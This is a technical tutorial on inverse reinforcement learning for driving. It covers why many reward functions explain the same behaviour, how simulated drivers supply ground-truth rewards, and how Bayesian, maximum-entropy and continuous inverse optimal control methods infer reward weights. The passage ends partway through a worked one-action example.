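# Evaluating recovered reward functions against ground truth in inverse reinforcement learning for driving

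## What a recovered reward is, and when there is a true one to compare it with

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone is trying to achieve from how they act. The answer is a reward function, a rule that gives each moment of behaviour a number. The person is assumed to act to collect a high total. Control engineers call the problem inverse optimal control. Early applications included helicopter aerobatics and predicting taxi routes.

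In the running example of *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), a car on an entry ramp has to join a busy motorway. The driver can speed up and merge ahead of the nearest car, or drop back and merge behind it. Which is better depends on how much this driver minds losing speed and how much room they like to leave. A programmer who wants an automated car to merge the same way could try to write those preferences as a reward. Arora and Doshi sketch one that, near the junction, gives +1 for any action that shrinks the speed difference between the two cars and −1 for any action that widens it. A car that collects this reward will match the speed of the traffic, but the reward doesn't encourage it to leave a safe gap. The programmer then has to add a term for the gap and keep tuning the balance between the two terms. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement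 Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) named driving as a task where it is hard to say exactly how different goals trade off. IRL starts from examples of good merges instead of a handwritten reward.

### The parts of the problem

The state describes the situation at one instant. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the smallest set of variables that, together with future inputs, determines the system's future behavior. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), which tests reward inference in a simulated merge, uses four numbers per car: two coordinates, a heading and a speed. An action is what the driver does during one time step, which in that simulation is a steering input and an acceleration. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions over time, and a demonstration is a trajectory given to the learning algorithm, or learner,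 as an example. The driver in a demonstration, human or simulated, is the demonstrator.

Most work on driving writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are quantities one can measure from the state and the action:

r(s, a) = w₁f₁(s, a) + w₂f₂(s, a) + … + wₖfₖ(s, a)

One feature might be the squared deviation from a target speed, another the squared distance from the centre of the lane, and a third the closeness of other cars. The weights w represent the driver's preferences among these features. A driver with a large penalty on speed deviation and a small one on closeness will squeeze into gaps that a driver with the two penalties reversed would not take.

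The return of a trajectory is its total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less:

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward received now.

Driving a car with a reward function requires a controller, a procedure that turns the reward function and the current state into an action. A common choice is model predictive control (MPC), which plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first action of the plan, and then plans again from the car's new state. The number of steps it plans ahead is its planning horizon. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, a horizon of five steps covers half a second of driving. Discounting gives later rewards less weight, whereas a horizon leaves out all rewards beyond it, which can be dangerous. Gammelli and colleagues describe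 a car that heads for an obstacle at speed and brakes too late because the obstacle's penalty entered its plans too late.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from the driving, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning and control start with the reward and work out how to drive. The learner has the demonstrations, the list of features and a model of how cars respond to steering and acceleration, and it looks for the weights that best explain what the demonstrator did.

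### Why anyone wants the reward

Behaviour cloning, which fits a direct map from states to actions, is a simpler way to make a car merge like a good driver, but the standard objection is that it gives no guidance in places the expert never drove. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't help at an unfamiliar one. If the robot instead learns a reward that favours fast roads with few stop signs, it can plan a route through streets that are new to it.

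The same goes for a change of vehicle. Imitating how someone merges in a small car also copies the distance at which a small car has to brake. A lorry needs a different distance, which its controller can work out from the lorry's own dynamics if the reward penalises closeness. Chan and colleagues give new environments and robots with different dynamics as two reasons to infer the reward instead of imitating. Simulation is another reason. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) recommends using recovered rewards to fill a simulator with realistic human drivers without designing each one's reward by hand.

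The evidence for this reuse is more mixed than the argument for it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) tested it on small artificial decision problems with 20 states and five actions, not on driving. Each learner saw 100 demonstrations and was scored on how much true reward it lost in the worst case across 1,000 environments with unfamiliar dynamics. A reward inferred under a single set of dynamics lost 18.2, more than the 15.1 lost by plain copying. When the demonstrations rotated through ten sets of dynamics, the loss of the inferred reward fell to 3.2. But a copying method that also learned across varied dynamics lost only 4.9, so most of the gain seems to have come from variety in the demonstrations and only some from inferring a reward. When the ten training environments differed from one another unevenly,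 inferring a reward from rotated demonstrations barely beat copying from a single environment (19.6 against 20.0). The loss dropped to 12.6 only when the learner chose which environments to watch the expert in.

The single-environment reward did badly because its demonstrations left part of the reward undetermined. That problem is as old as the field.

### Many rewards fit the same driving

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the set of all rewards under which a given behaviour is optimal, and found the size of that set to be a key issue for every algorithm they derived. A toy merge illustrates what the set contains. The driver has two plans, each two steps long, with no discounting. Merging now gives a reward of −2 for hard acceleration and then −1, for a return of −3. Waiting gives −1 and then −4, because the ramp is running out, for a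 return of −5, so the best plan is to merge now.

If every weight is zero, both plans return 0, and so does driving into the barrier. All plans are then equally good, so the demonstration is optimal. A learner required only to find a reward under which the demonstration is optimal can therefore always output the all-zero reward.

**Rescaling.** Multiply the reward by ten and the returns become −30 and −50. Merging now still wins, as it would with any positive multiplier.

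Rescaling the reward changes the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational driver, who chooses at random with better actions exponentially more likely, but not that of a driver who always takes the best plan. In the simplest version of the Boltzmann model, if the return from merging is higher by 2, the odds in favour of merging are about 7 to 1. Multiplying the reward by 10 widens the gap to 20 and raises the odds to nearly 500 million to 1. The scale of the reward therefore affects how consistent the driver is, but the learner can infer the scale only if it is given the driver's noise level. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) points out that a rescaled reward with a matching change in the noise predicts exactly the same choices.

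Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change which behaviour is better when episodes vary in length. Suppose the episode ends as soon as the car has merged, and that a two-step merge has a return of −3 and a four-step merge has a return of −5. Adding 2 to the reward at every step changes the returns to 1 and 3, so the slower merge becomes the better one. The same review allows constant shifts only where the episode length is fixed or otherwise controlled.

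**Potential-based shaping.** Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and change the reward to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the state that follows. In the toy merge, let the motorway lane have potential 10, and let the ramp and the end of the episode have potential 0. The two rewards for merging now change from −2 and −1 to 8 and −11, and their sum is still −3. Waiting keeps its −1 and −4.

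The numbers are very different from the old ones, but the ranking of the plans is the same because the added terms cancel in pairs along the trajectory. Over T steps they sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The Φ(s₀) term depends only on where the car starts, so it is the same for every plan, and the γᵀΦ(s_T) term vanishes if the potential is zero once the task is over. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that shaping always preserves the best behaviour. They also proved that adding any other kind of reward may change which behaviour is best, unless one assumes more about the environment.

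More data does not remove this ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. Kang (2026) states in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that, for drivers who choose with Boltzmann noise, two rewards produce the same behaviour if and only if they differ by a shaping term, given fixed dynamics, discount factor and noise level.

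Two rewards that are equivalent for a driver with full foresight can lead a driver with a short planning horizon to act differently, because the potentials may not cancel. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the finite-horizon result on the condition that the potential after the last step is zero. A controller that stops adding up rewards before the task ends breaks that condition, because the potential of the last state it considers stays in its total. With a horizon of one step, the toy driver waits under the original reward, which gives −2 for merging and −1 for waiting, but merges under the shaped reward, which gives 8 for merging and −1 for waiting.

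Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few named features removes much of the freedom in choosing a reward, since a shaping term is rarely such a sum. The restriction doesn't rule out the zero reward or fix the scale, and it can add ambiguities of its own. In Chan and colleagues' merge, each lane has a feature for the squared distance to its centre, and another feature measures the squared distance to the nearest centre. Once the car is closer to the right lane than to any other, the nearest-centre and right-lane features are equal, so their weights can be distinguished only from the earlier part of the manoeuvre.

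So a learner can work correctly and still return reward values that differ from the true ones. Anyone comparing the two has to decide which differences matter, and some distances between reward functions are designed to ignore those that come from shaping.

### Where a true reward exists

All of this assumes that there is a true reward to compare with, but no one can look one up for a human driver. The NGSIM trajectory dataset, for example, records how cars moved in real freeway traffic but not what their drivers wanted.

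Chan and colleagues consider and reject using real people's reward functions as ground truth. An experimenter would collect examples of volunteers' behaviour, each paired with the reward function behind it, and try to predict the reward function from the behaviour. But the experimenter would have to obtain those reward functions either by inferring them from behaviour, which is the method under test, or by asking the volunteers, which requires a theory of how people's reports relate to their preferences. If that theory is wrong, the prediction can match the reward function derived from the reports even though both are mistaken. Studying how a particular bias affects the inference also requires demonstrators with only that bias, and real people have a mixture of biases, some not yet discovered.

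Researchers can obtain a true reward by simulating the driver. The experimenter chooses the reward weights, and a program drives according to them. The learner sees only the driving, and the experimenter compares the weights it recovers with the chosen ones, which are the true reward by construction. Arora and Doshi's preferred error measure, the difference in true return between the demonstrator's behaviour and the learned behaviour, also requires the true reward, so they note that it belongs to the development stage of a method. Researchers who work with human recordings have to rely on indirect checks, such as how closely the predicted driving resembles the recorded driving.

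A simulated driver behaves the way its author thinks people drive, and in the merging study its true reward is a weighted sum of features that the learner also has. A real driver's reward may not be a weighted sum of the learner's features. Failure under these conditions is therefore strong evidence against a method, but success is weaker evidence for it, because the learner could not rely on the same conditions on the road.

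### Three places for a controller

Even with the true weights on file, a comparison never involves rewards alone. Chan and colleagues describe the demonstrator as a planner, a function that takes in reward weights and gives back a way of behaving. In the vocabulary of driving that is a controller, and an evaluation needs one at three points:

true weights → *controller* → demonstrations → learner, with an *assumed controller* → recovered weights → *controller* → new driving

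A controller produces the demonstrations. In the merging study, this controller is MPC with a short horizon. It plans only a few steps ahead using the true reward, so the driving may not be optimal for that reward.

The learner has to assume something about how the demonstrator turns preferences into actions, because the same late braking can come from a driver who cares little about collisions or from one who cares a great deal but saw the obstacle late. Chan and colleagues give the learner the demonstrator's exact horizon in their main driving experiment. Without that information, a learner that assumes full foresight would attribute the late braking to the reward weights.

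To score a recovered reward by the driving it produces rather than by its weights, the experimenter has a controller drive using the recovered reward, then scores the result with the true reward. This controller may not match the one that produced the demonstrations or the one the learner assumed. If its planning horizon is too short, it can brake late even with exactly the right weights, and the recovered reward gets a poor score because of a planning fault.

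## Building the simulated merging test

Chan and colleagues simulate a merge with three cars. Two of them drive one behind the other in the right lane at a constant speed of 0.8, in the simulator's own units. The third, the demonstrator, is rewarded for being in the right lane and for driving at 1.2. It can't do both for long, because a car that merges between the other two has to slow down to their speed. The reward weights matter because of this conflict. On an empty road, the demonstrator could move over and hold 1.2 whether its weight on speed was large or small.

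### How the cars move

Each car is a point mass with a position (x, y), a heading h and a speed v. The driver controls a steering input u₁ and an acceleration input u₂. With α for the friction coefficient, the rates of change are

- position: ẋ = v cos h and ẏ = v sin h
- heading: ḣ = v u₁
- speed: v̇ = u₂ − αv

The same steering input turns a fast car more quickly than a slow one, and doesn't turn a stationary car at all. Friction grows with speed, so a driver has to keep u₂ at αv to hold a speed v.

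The simulation moves in steps of dt = 0.1 seconds. In each step it first works out a speed for the interval, v̄ = v + 0.5 u₂ dt, and then makes four changes:

- Δx = v̄ cos h dt
- Δy = v̄ sin h dt
- Δh = v̄ u₁ dt
- Δv = (u₂ − αv) dt

In this example, x runs along the road, y runs across it with right as negative, and α is 1, an illustrative value because Chan and colleagues don't give theirs. The car starts at (0, 0) with heading 0 and speed 1.2. The driver steers right with u₁ = −0.5 and eases off to u₂ = 0.8. Then v̄ is 1.24, so the car moves 0.124 along the road. Its heading changes by 1.24 × (−0.5) × 0.1 = −0.062 radians and its speed by (0.8 − 1.2) × 0.1 = −0.04. The new state is x = 0.124, y = 0, h = −0.062, v = 1.16.

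The car hasn't moved sideways yet, because the heading was still 0 when the step began. If the driver repeats the same inputs, the second step takes the car to x = 0.244 and y = −0.007. Steering therefore affects the lane position one step late, so a driver who plans three steps ahead benefits from a steering input for at most two of those steps.

In this example, the car's position advances at a speed of 1.24 even though the car slows from 1.2 to 1.16 during the step, because the interval speed v̄ includes the acceleration input but not the friction. Replacing v̄ with the true average speed will change the simulated driving slightly.

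### What the demonstrator wants

The features in the demonstrator's reward, written as penalties with cᵢ for the centre of lane i, are:

- **speed:** −(v − 1.2)²
- **each lane:** −(y − cᵢ)², one feature per lane
- **nearest lane:** −(y − cᵢ)² for whichever centre is closest
- **collision:** a smooth penalty for being close to another car

A car stuck at 0.8 misses its target speed by 0.4, which gives a squared error of 0.16. The penalty per step is 0.08 with a speed weight of 0.5 and 0.64 with a weight of 4, so a driver with the higher weight has much more reason to look for a way past.

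The separate lane features set the driver's preferred position across the road, but on their own they can place it between lanes. With a weight of 1 on the left lane and 3 on the right, the combined penalty is smallest three quarters of the way from the centre of the left lane to the centre of the right. The nearest-lane feature corrects for this by penalising a car that straddles a line.

### Planning horizons and conditions

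The simulation is too complex for Chan and colleagues to compute the best possible trajectory, so the demonstrator uses model predictive control (MPC) with a planning horizon of 3, 5 or 7 steps. Since each step has two inputs, the controller chooses 6, 10 or 14 numbers each time it plans.

The longest planning horizon, seven steps, covers only 0.7 seconds. At its target speed, the demonstrator gains roughly 0.04 on the traffic per step, or 0.28 over the longest horizon and 0.12 over the shortest. The seven-step driver represents the rational human in this experiment, but it is rational only compared with the other two, since none of the three plans a whole manoeuvre of several seconds.

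Chan and colleagues run two kinds of inference on the driving. For Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to each candidate reward, they set the speed weight to 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 and leave the other weights unchanged. Testing each of these four values at three horizons gives 12 conditions. For continuous inverse optimal control (CIOC), which looks for the single best-fitting set of weights, they use only a speed weight of 1, which gives 3 conditions, one for each horizon.

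### The simulator's earlier uses

The simulator comes from work on a different problem, how a robot car can plan with other drivers' responses in mind, for example by merging in front of someone to make them slow down (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016, *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*). The robot car needed a model of the person, which the researchers learned by applying IRL to data from a human driver whose true reward was unknown. Sadigh's doctoral thesis covering this work, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the data as demonstrations by a single human driver among automated cars on precomputed routes.

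In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) tested a learner against a reward they had chosen. The learner shows a simulated user two short trajectories, and the user picks the better one using the reward's hidden weights. The learner estimates the weights from these choices rather than from watching anyone drive. According to the thesis, each trajectory lasts five steps, and the estimated weights were close to the hidden ones after 200 comparisons.

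Later researchers used a version of this set-up, called Driver, as a benchmark. Driver is a different test from the merge, although the two look much alike on screen. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) used Driver to compare ways of choosing several questions at once. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) used it to argue for judging a learner by the paths it produces.

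| | Merging test | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| Other cars | two, at constant speed in the right lane | one, on a set course |
| Features | speed, each lane, nearest lane, collision | speed, nearest lane, heading, distance to the other car |
| True rewards | four values of one weight | weights drawn at random |
| Learner's evidence | driving | choices between two trajectories |

The last row matters most here because a simulated user in Driver compares finished trajectories rather than planning them, so a short planning horizon can't distort the evidence. Results from Driver can therefore help with choosing rewards and scenes, but they can't show how a short horizon affects demonstrations.

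### What a rebuild has to supply

Chan and colleagues' description is enough to program the cars but not to reproduce the paper's numbers. It omits the friction coefficient, the weights on everything except speed, the number and width of the lanes, the cars' starting positions, the collision formula, any limits on steering and acceleration, and the length of an episode.

The missing weights are the most serious gap. A speed weight of 4 is large if the lane weights are around 1 but negligible if they are around 100, so readers cannot tell from the published range how different the four drivers are.

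An obvious candidate for the collision term is Sadigh's bell-shaped penalty, which is longer in the direction of travel than across it. In simple form it is exp(−p²/a² − q²/b²), where p is the distance to the other car along the heading, q is the sideways distance, and a is larger than b. A car just ahead therefore adds a larger penalty than one equally far away in the next lane. Sadigh's lane features are also bell-shaped, but a squared distance from the lane would suit the merge better. Far from the lane, a bell curve is nearly flat, so a controller that improves its plan by following the slope would get little guidance towards the lane. The slope of a squared distance gets steeper the further away the car is.

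The controller's optimiser is also unspecified. Wilde and colleagues ran Driver with L-BFGS, a standard method that improves a plan by following the slope of the reward, and found that it could return suboptimal paths. To work around this, they compared each result with a set of precomputed paths and kept the better one. In the merge, a demonstrator whose optimiser gets stuck may drive badly for reasons unrelated to its horizon, so a rebuild should at least start each search from several plans.

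### Choices in the design

When only one weight varies, across four values, any difference between the demonstrations at a given horizon must come from how much the driver cares about speed. Bayesian inference also needs little computation, because the learner only has to consider four candidates. But this design doesn't test whether the learner could recover an unknown collision weight, and the CIOC results are based on a single true reward. Drawing all the weights at random, as in Driver, covers a much wider range of rewards, but some of them make no sense. Wilde and colleagues point out that a negative weight on heading rewards a car for not following the road. Random draws from a range that produces recognisable driving would probably be the best compromise.

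Testing more ground-truth rewards doesn't help if they all lead to the same driving. Wilde and colleagues drew 3,000 random weight vectors for Driver and computed the best path for each. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths fell into a few clusters, even though the car could steer and accelerate by any amount. It is therefore worth simulating the driving that each candidate reward produces before running any inference, because when two rewards produce identical demonstrations, a poor score reflects the scene rather than the algorithm.

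Chan and colleagues use the merge partly to test whether a short horizon makes different rewards easier to tell apart. The visible difference in their demonstrations is that some short-horizon drivers with a high speed weight leave the road to overtake, while the others merge. The merge's feature list lacks the penalty near the road edge that Sadigh's list includes. Adding one might stop the overtaking and remove the difference that the learner relies on.

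Constant-speed traffic keeps the planning simple. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) describes constant velocity as the simplest prediction a robot car can make about a person, and in the simulated merge that prediction is exactly right. An error in the recovered weights therefore can't come from a demonstrator that mispredicted the other cars' motion. However, the other cars never make room for the merging car, although drivers at a real ramp often do.

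The amount of evidence depends on the number of starting positions. With the same weights, horizon, start and optimiser settings, an MPC driver of this kind drives the same way every time, so extra demonstrations are useful only if they start differently. Chan and colleagues don't state the number of starts or demonstrations per condition. The three CIOC conditions also use settings that already appear among the 12 Bayesian ones, so the whole driving experiment could be based on as few as 12 drives. For their small artificial decision problems, they do report using 20 random problems, with ten trajectories from each start state they used.

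The evidence is mixed on whether one starting state is enough. Sadigh and colleagues warn in the 2017 paper that a learned reward depends strongly on the environments and trajectories in the training data. Wilde and colleagues moved the other car in Driver to five new starting states and found that path error in the original scene correlated strongly with path error in the new ones (0.92). With a longer list of features, the correlation fell to 0.80. In a third task, where a mobile robot crossed areas that each had their own penalty, there was no correlation, because a route through one part of the building gave too little information about the others. The collision term in the merge is somewhat similar, because a demonstrator that never comes near another car gives almost no information about how heavily it penalizes being close to one. The starting states should therefore include some tight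 gaps.

Finally, giving the learner exactly the features of the true reward helps isolate the effect of the planning horizon, but it removes a difficulty of learning from real people. Sadigh notes that the designers may have forgotten a feature that matters to the person, in which case the learner may never converge to the true reward. Adding features doesn't reliably solve this. When Wilde and colleagues added features such as sideways movement and minimum speed to Driver, both learning methods they compared made little progress towards the true weights, even though the simulated user's reward used exactly those features.

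Too few features can also hide differences between drivers. Most participants in Sadigh's usability study ended up with very similar weights, which Sadigh attributes to the limits of the features and the simulator. Two of the ten users in Bıyık and Sadigh's study stood out. One preferred collisions to leaving the road, and the other treated some collisions as near misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed. A rebuild of the merge could directly measure how much the recovered weights depend on the choice of features by withholding one, such as the collision term, from the learner while the demonstrator keeps using it.

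## Inferring the reward from the demonstrations

A learner usually tries some reward weights, computes how probable the recorded driving would be for a driver with those weights, and then searches for weights that make it more probable.

That probability is hard to compute because it depends on everything the driver could have done instead, and continuous steering and acceleration allow infinitely many alternatives. Bayesian IRL, maximum-entropy IRL and continuous inverse optimal control (CIOC) handle these alternatives differently, and each makes assumptions that can affect the recovered weights.

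### Bayesian inference

Bayesian IRL starts with a probability for every candidate reward, the prior P(w). The likelihood, P(ξ | w), is the probability that a driver with weights w produces the trajectory ξ. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and divides by the total over all candidates, which gives the posterior:

P(w | ξ) = P(ξ | w) P(w) / Σ P(ξ | w′) P(w′)

In the merging study, the candidates are the four speed weights, each with a prior of 1/4. The learner divides each weight's likelihood by the sum of all four to get the posterior distribution. This distribution can show that two speed weights explain the driving equally well, which a single best estimate would not show.

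The usual likelihood assumes a Boltzmann-rational driver. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a product over the observed steps, where the probability of action a in state s is

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, and a larger β means a more consistent driver. The Q-values depend on the reward, so the learner has to solve the planning problem again for each candidate reward. That was manageable in Chan and colleagues' decision problems, which had 10 states and 64 candidate rewards. Six driving weights with ten possible values each would make a million candidates. Many Bayesian methods therefore sample rewards with a random walk that visits probable ones more often, but the original version still had to plan repeatedly.

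Bajgar and colleagues avoid the repeated planning by inferring Q-values first and computing the reward from them. Computing Q-values from a reward takes a lot of computation, but the reward can be recovered from Q-values by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from Q(s, a). Their method trains a neural network to represent a distribution over Q-values and derives the distribution over rewards from it. On 100 random grid worlds with known rewards, its 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states. The intervals of AVRIL, an earlier fast method, did so in only 52%, so they greatly understated the uncertainty. The new method also learned to drive in a highway simulator, where the researchers measured the return and how well the method predicted expert actions, but not how accurately it recovered the reward. Its likelihood sums over a list of actions, so using the method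 for the merge would require dividing steering and acceleration into discrete levels.

### A likelihood for driving without randomness

The Boltzmann likelihood doesn't fit the merging study's MPC demonstrator, which is deterministic. Its true likelihood is 1 for weights that reproduce the recorded drive exactly and 0 for all others, so a difference of one millimetre between two drives would be enough to identify the speed weight with certainty. A useful likelihood has to treat such small differences as noise, even though the simulation is noise-free.

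Chan and colleagues call their solution a "fake" observation model. For each candidate w, they take the trajectory ξ_w that a driver with those weights would produce, and compare its average features with those of the demonstration. The likelihood is a Gaussian in the difference:

P(ξ | w) ∝ exp(−dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d), where d = f̄(ξ) − f̄(ξ_w)

The bar denotes the average over the trajectory, and Σ is a covariance matrix that sets how large a difference must be to count. The formula in the appendix lacks the minus sign, so taken literally, it would make a candidate more probable the worse it matched the demonstration. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the reported posteriors for the short horizons are much better than guessing, and with the sign reversed they would be worse than guessing. The factor of one half in the standard Gaussian is also missing, but that only rescales Σ.

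Suppose the only feature is the squared speed error, and the demonstration comes from the driver with a speed weight of 1. The driving in this example is invented:

| Speed weight | Average squared speed error | Posterior with spread 0.02 | Posterior with spread 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

For a weight of 2, the difference from the demonstration is 0.01. Dividing by the spread of 0.02 and squaring gives 0.25, so the likelihood is e^(−0.25), or 0.78, compared with 1 for the true weight. The learner rules out the driver with a weight of 4 because that driver behaves quite differently, but it can barely distinguish between the other three.

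The last two columns come from the same driving, but doubling the spread lowers the probability of the true weight from 0.47 to 0.37. A spread of 0.001 would raise it almost to 1. The posterior's confidence, and any score based on it, such as log loss, therefore depa partly on a number the experimenter chose. Chan and colleagues don't explain how they set Σ, but their notation suggests a separate matrix for each candidate. If so, the Gaussian's normalising factor also differs between candidates and has to stay in the formula. Anyone rebuilding the test should report the posterior for several spreads.

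A finite list of candidates isn't essential if the prior and the likelihood have convenient shapes. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, update the weights each time a person corrects a car that is driving itself. They start with a Gaussian prior around the current weights. Their likelihood grows exponentially with the improvement in reward that the correction brings, minus a penalty for large corrections. With steering corrections alone, the most probable new weights are

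w_new = w_old + Σ_prior (Φ_corrected − Φ_planned)

where Φ is the vector of feature totals along a trajectory and Σ_prior is the covariance of the prior. If the corrected path stays further from traffic cones, the weight on that distance goes up. But the same turn of the wheel may also take the car away from a puddle, and the formula then raises both weights. *QuickLAP* uses a language model to interpret what the person says at the same moment, such as "Stay far from the cones!", and concentrates the update on the features they mean. Across a driving simulator and a robot-arm task, this cut the error in the learned reward by more than 70% compared with corrections alone and with simpler ways of adding language.

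### Maximum-entropy IRL

Maximum-entropy IRL applies Boltzmann noise to whole trajectories instead of single actions. If R_w(ξ) is the total reward of trajectory ξ under weights w, then

P(ξ | w) = exp(R_w(ξ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(R_w(τ)) over all possible trajectories τ

The name "maximum entropy" comes from the argument for this formula. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the model as the distribution that matches the demonstrator's average features and is otherwise as random as possible. The learner then looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable.

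The normalising constant Z is easy to compute in the toy merge, where the only two plans return −3 and −5, so Z is e⁻³ + e⁻⁵. In the merging simulator, five seconds of driving take 50 steps with two inputs each, so even with only ten levels per input, Z would be a sum over 10¹⁰⁰ trajectories. Dynamic programming shortens the sum by working through states instead of trajectories, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe them. The learner also has to recompute Z whenever it changes the weights.

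The slope of the log likelihood shows what the alternatives are for. For one demonstration, it is

f(ξ) − Σ P(τ | w) f(τ)

which is the demonstration's feature totals minus the totals that the model expects from a driver with the current weights. If the demonstrator strays further from the target speed than the model expects, the learner lowers the weight on speed. It stops when the two sides match. The alternatives enter only through an average, and one can estimate an average from a sample.

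*Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) generates the sample with a motion planner. The planner first finds collision-free paths along the road, then smooths them into curves that a car can follow. It then gives each path a range of speed profiles, with separate groups for yielding to the other car and for passing first. The learner produces the trajectories once, before adjusting the weights.

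However, a planner doesn't sample evenly. If it returns forty gentle merges and two abrupt ones, a plain sum counts the gentle option forty times. Wu and colleagues correct for this by dividing the feature space into bins and resampling so that each bin holds about the same number of trajectories. In recordings of cars merging into a roundabout, this raised the log likelihood of the test drives from −557 to −516 but slightly increased the average position error.

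Wu and colleagues' method took five minutes to learn from 150 pairs of interacting cars, whereas CIOC took 90 minutes on the same data. Their method also gave the test drives a higher likelihood than CIOC. However, they calculated that likelihood with their own samples as the alternatives, which may have favoured their method.

The choice of samples can bias the weights too. Every sampled path is free of collisions, so the learner never compares the demonstration with a crash and gets little evidence about how much the driver wants to avoid one. A sampler that pulls paths towards lane centres would probably also miss paths that overtake off the road, so the learner couldn't learn anything from a driver's decision to reject them.

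One way around this is to define the driver's options as the motions a planner generates. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) uses the finite set of candidates from the vehicle's own planner, and treats the candidate closest to the recorded motion as the driver's choice. Z is then a finite sum that can be computed exactly. The weights describe how to choose among that planner's candidates, so they may not carry over to a different planner.

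In *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2019) draw new trajectories from the model as the weights change. Their sampler starts with a sequence of actions and repeatedly moves it slightly towards lower cost while adding random noise. Without the noise, the sampler becomes an ordinary optimiser that finds one good trajectory. In that case, the learner adjusts the weights until the features of the optimal driving match those of the recorded driving on average, and it no longer accounts for why drivers vary.

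*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) also uses an optimiser to produce the alternative trajectories. At each iteration, the optimiser finds the best trajectory under the current weights, and the learner changes the weights to make the demonstration more probable than that trajectory. Before accepting the change, the learner solves the control problem again and checks that the new trajectory is closer to the demonstration in features or in cost. In three simulated tasks where a point mass steers round obstacles, the method finished in six iterations or fewer, with only the latest trajectory as the alternative. It requires solving at least one control problem per iteration, and more whenever the learner retries with a smaller change.

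### Continuous inverse optimal control

*Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (CIOC; Levine and Koltun, 2012) starts from the maximum-entropy model and replaces the total reward with a quadratic approximation around the demonstration. This Laplace approximation turns the normalizing constant Z into the integral of a Gaussian, which has an exact formula, so CIOC needs neither samples nor repeated planning.

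Let u be the vector of all the demonstrated actions, r(u) their total reward, and ũ any other sequence of n actions from the same starting state. The probability of the demonstration is

P(u) = exp(r(u)) / ∫ exp(r(ũ)) dũ

Let d = ũ − u, and let g and H be the gradient and the Hessian of the total reward with respect to the actions, both taken at the demonstration. The gradient gives the slope of the reward in each direction, and the Hessian gives its curvature. A second-order Taylor expansion is

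r(ũ) ≈ r(u) + dᵀg + ½dᵀHd

When this goes into the integral, the factor exp(r(u)) cancels between top and bottom, leaving

P(u) ≈ 1 / ∫ exp(dᵀg + ½dᵀHd) dd

The next step is to complete the square:

dᵀg + ½dᵀHd = ½(d + H⁻¹g)ᵀH(d + H⁻¹g) − ½gᵀH⁻¹g

The last term doesn't depend on d and comes out of the integral. If the reward curves downwards in every direction, what remains is a Gaussian centred on −H⁻¹g, and its integral is (2π)^(n/2) |−H|^(−1/2). Taking logarithms gives the quantity that CIOC maximises:

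log P(u) ≈ ½gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (n/2) log 2π

The first term is zero if the gradient is zero and negative otherwise. In the quadratic approximation, the best nearby action sequence lies at d = −H⁻¹g, and its reward exceeds the demonstration's by −½gᵀH⁻¹g. So the first term penalizes reward weights by the amount of reward that the demonstrator could have gained, under those weights, with small changes to the driving.

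The second term is larger when the reward falls steeply in every direction away from the demonstration. It excludes the all-zero reward, which would otherwise get a perfect score from the first term because all its gradients are zero. When the weights are zero, the Hessian is also zero, so its log determinant goes to minus infinity.

### A one-action example

Suppose the driver chooses a single number u, and the reward is

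r(u) = −a(u − 1)² − bu²

The first feature pulls u towards 1 and the second pulls it towards 0. The demonstrator chooses u = 0.75. At that point,

g = 2a(1 − 0.75) − 2b(0.75) = 0.5a − 1.5b

H = −2(a + b)

The gradient vanishes when a = 3b, so the weights must stand at 3 to 1. This reward is exactly quadratic, so the Laplace approximation introduces no error. The log likelihoods, including the constant of −0.919, are:

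| a, b | g | H | First term | Second term | Log likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
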